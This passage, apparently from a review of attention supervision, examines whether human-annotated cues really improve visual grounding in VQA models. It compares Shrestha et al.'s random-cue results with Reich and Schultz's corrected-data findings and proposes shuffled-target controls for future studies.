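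This supports their conclusion by showing how much the score depends on the full text. It also weakens some of the earlier evidence that supervision makes attention faithful. In the SRA hate speech classifier and in Vargas and colleagues' retriever, sufficiency improved while comprehensiveness barely changed or got slightly worse. Sufficiency may have improved because the models handle the surrounding words differently, rather than because they rely more on the highlighted ones.

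### Random cues that worked as well as human ones

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) give the clearest warning against treating accuracy as proof of grounding. They examined HINT, which trains a network's gradients to rank image regions as people do, and SCR, a related method that penalises the network when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does. Both had improved accuracy by eight to ten points on VQA-CP, a dataset where the common answers differ between training and test.

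Shrestha and colleagues kept the training methods but replaced the human cues. One version inverted the cues, so the network learned to rely on the regions people considered irrelevant. Another gave each region a random importance that stayed fixed throughout training, and a third drew new random values every epoch. The table gives test accuracy on VQA-CP (%), averaged over five runs.

| Cues | HINT | SCR |
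|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The cues made no measurable difference. The networks trained on different cues also tended to get the same questions right and wrong, agreeing on about 90% or more of them.

Their explanation is that both methods make the network forget which answers were common in training, which helps when those answers are misleading in the test. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. On the ordinary VQA v2 dataset, where the common answers stay the same, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

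To test this explanation, Shrestha and colleagues removed the cues and added a loss that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. This loss can't teach the network where to look, yet applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP, as good as the result with human cues.

The human cues made the networks somewhat better at using the right regions, but this added nothing to accuracy. For 29.8% of HINT's correct answers, the region with the most influence was among the three that people considered most relevant. The figure was 19.8% for SCR, and both were higher than with the irrelevant or random cues.

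These results show that even a gain of eight points can come from something other than the evidence in the target, but they don't directly test attention supervision, because HINT and SCR train gradients. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied HINT's ranking loss to attention instead, accuracy on VQA-CP didn't rise. Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy as well, because a network that had learned to use the image shouldn't become much worse on the questions it trained on.

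### When the image features lack the evidence

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, reply that such experiments gave grounding methods little chance to work. The networks receive a list of objects from a detector instead of the picture itself, and the detector may have missed or mislabeled the relevant object. In the GQA dataset, only 30% of the training questions came with all the information needed to answer them.

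The usual way of choosing cues makes this worse because it marks any detected object that overlaps enough with a relevant region, even if the detector has mislabeled the object. This method marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but only 2.6 of them also had the right name and attributes. Since more than half of the marked objects were mislabeled, it is less surprising that random ones do as well.

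Reich and Schultz corrected both problems. They described each object by its name, attributes and position, added missing information to the training examples, and marked only objects whose content matched. One method they tested, AttAlign, is plain attention supervision with a penalty based on cosine similarity. The table shows its percentage accuracy on questions where the answer distribution differs from training but the detector has supplied the necessary evidence.

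| Training data | Without attention supervision | With attention supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Original objects, cues matched by location | 55.92 | 55.25 |
| Corrected objects, cues matched by location | 62.54 | 63.99 |
| Corrected objects, cues matched by content | 62.54 | 66.17 |

Under the original conditions, attention supervision slightly lowered accuracy. With corrected objects and cues, it added 3.6 points, and more than half of that came from choosing the cues by content. The last two rows have the same inputs and penalty, so this part of the gain must come from better targets.

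Forgetting common answers doesn't fully explain the gain either. On questions with the same answer distribution as the training data, supervision still raised the score by 1.3 points when the evidence was present. When questions with missing evidence were included, it lowered the score by 0.4 points.

The two studies are compatible. Reich and Schultz show that attention supervision can help a network use visual evidence when the evidence is there, but the random cues are still good evidence that the earlier gains on VQA-CP didn't come from better use of the image. The corrected training data also require detailed annotations of every object, which most developers don't have.

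### The control a new study needs

A study that claims better grounding should train the same model three times, once without the penalty, once with the real targets and once with shuffled or random ones. Two studies described earlier ran a version of the random-target control. Patro and colleagues' model did much worse with random targets than with their heatmaps, and the sign-language model gained nothing from random movement peaks. Neither *Gaze-VLM* nor *GazeAct* has a control with shuffled gaze, and Kamp and colleagues have none with random rationales.

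For images, the simplest control is to give each picture another picture's target. The targets keep their usual sharpness and centre bias, and lose only their connection to the picture. Texts vary in length, so researchers can instead move the highlights to random words in the same text. This keeps the number of marked words, which matters in data like the argument sentences, where the presence of any highlight reveals the label. If the real targets still do better than the random ones, the reason must be which words they mark.

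The effect of wrong targets also depends on whether they stay fixed. If researchers draw new ones in every epoch, forward KL pulls attention towards their average, as it does when annotators disagree. Redrawing random words therefore has about the same effect as an even target. Reshuffling the maps between pictures is like using the average map, which is often a blob in the centre. The even and central targets in *GazeAct* are close to these redrawn controls, but not to a fixed shuffle, which keeps pulling attention towards the same wrong place in each picture.

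Researchers should also tune λ separately for the wrong targets. *GazeAct* got its best results with real gaze at λ = 0.001 and doesn't mention a separate search for the other targets. A wrong target that hurts performance at one value of λ might have no effect, or even help a little, at another. If the search includes zero, the control should do no worse than ordinary training, apart from noise, which makes it harder for the real targets to outperform it.

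If the wrong targets do as well as the real ones, developers can keep the gain without paying for annotations. If the real targets do better, the information about location was useful, and annotations may be worth their cost. Even then, the attention maps may not show what the model's decisions depend on, because the model could learn better features from the annotations and use them through heads or positions that the maps leave out.
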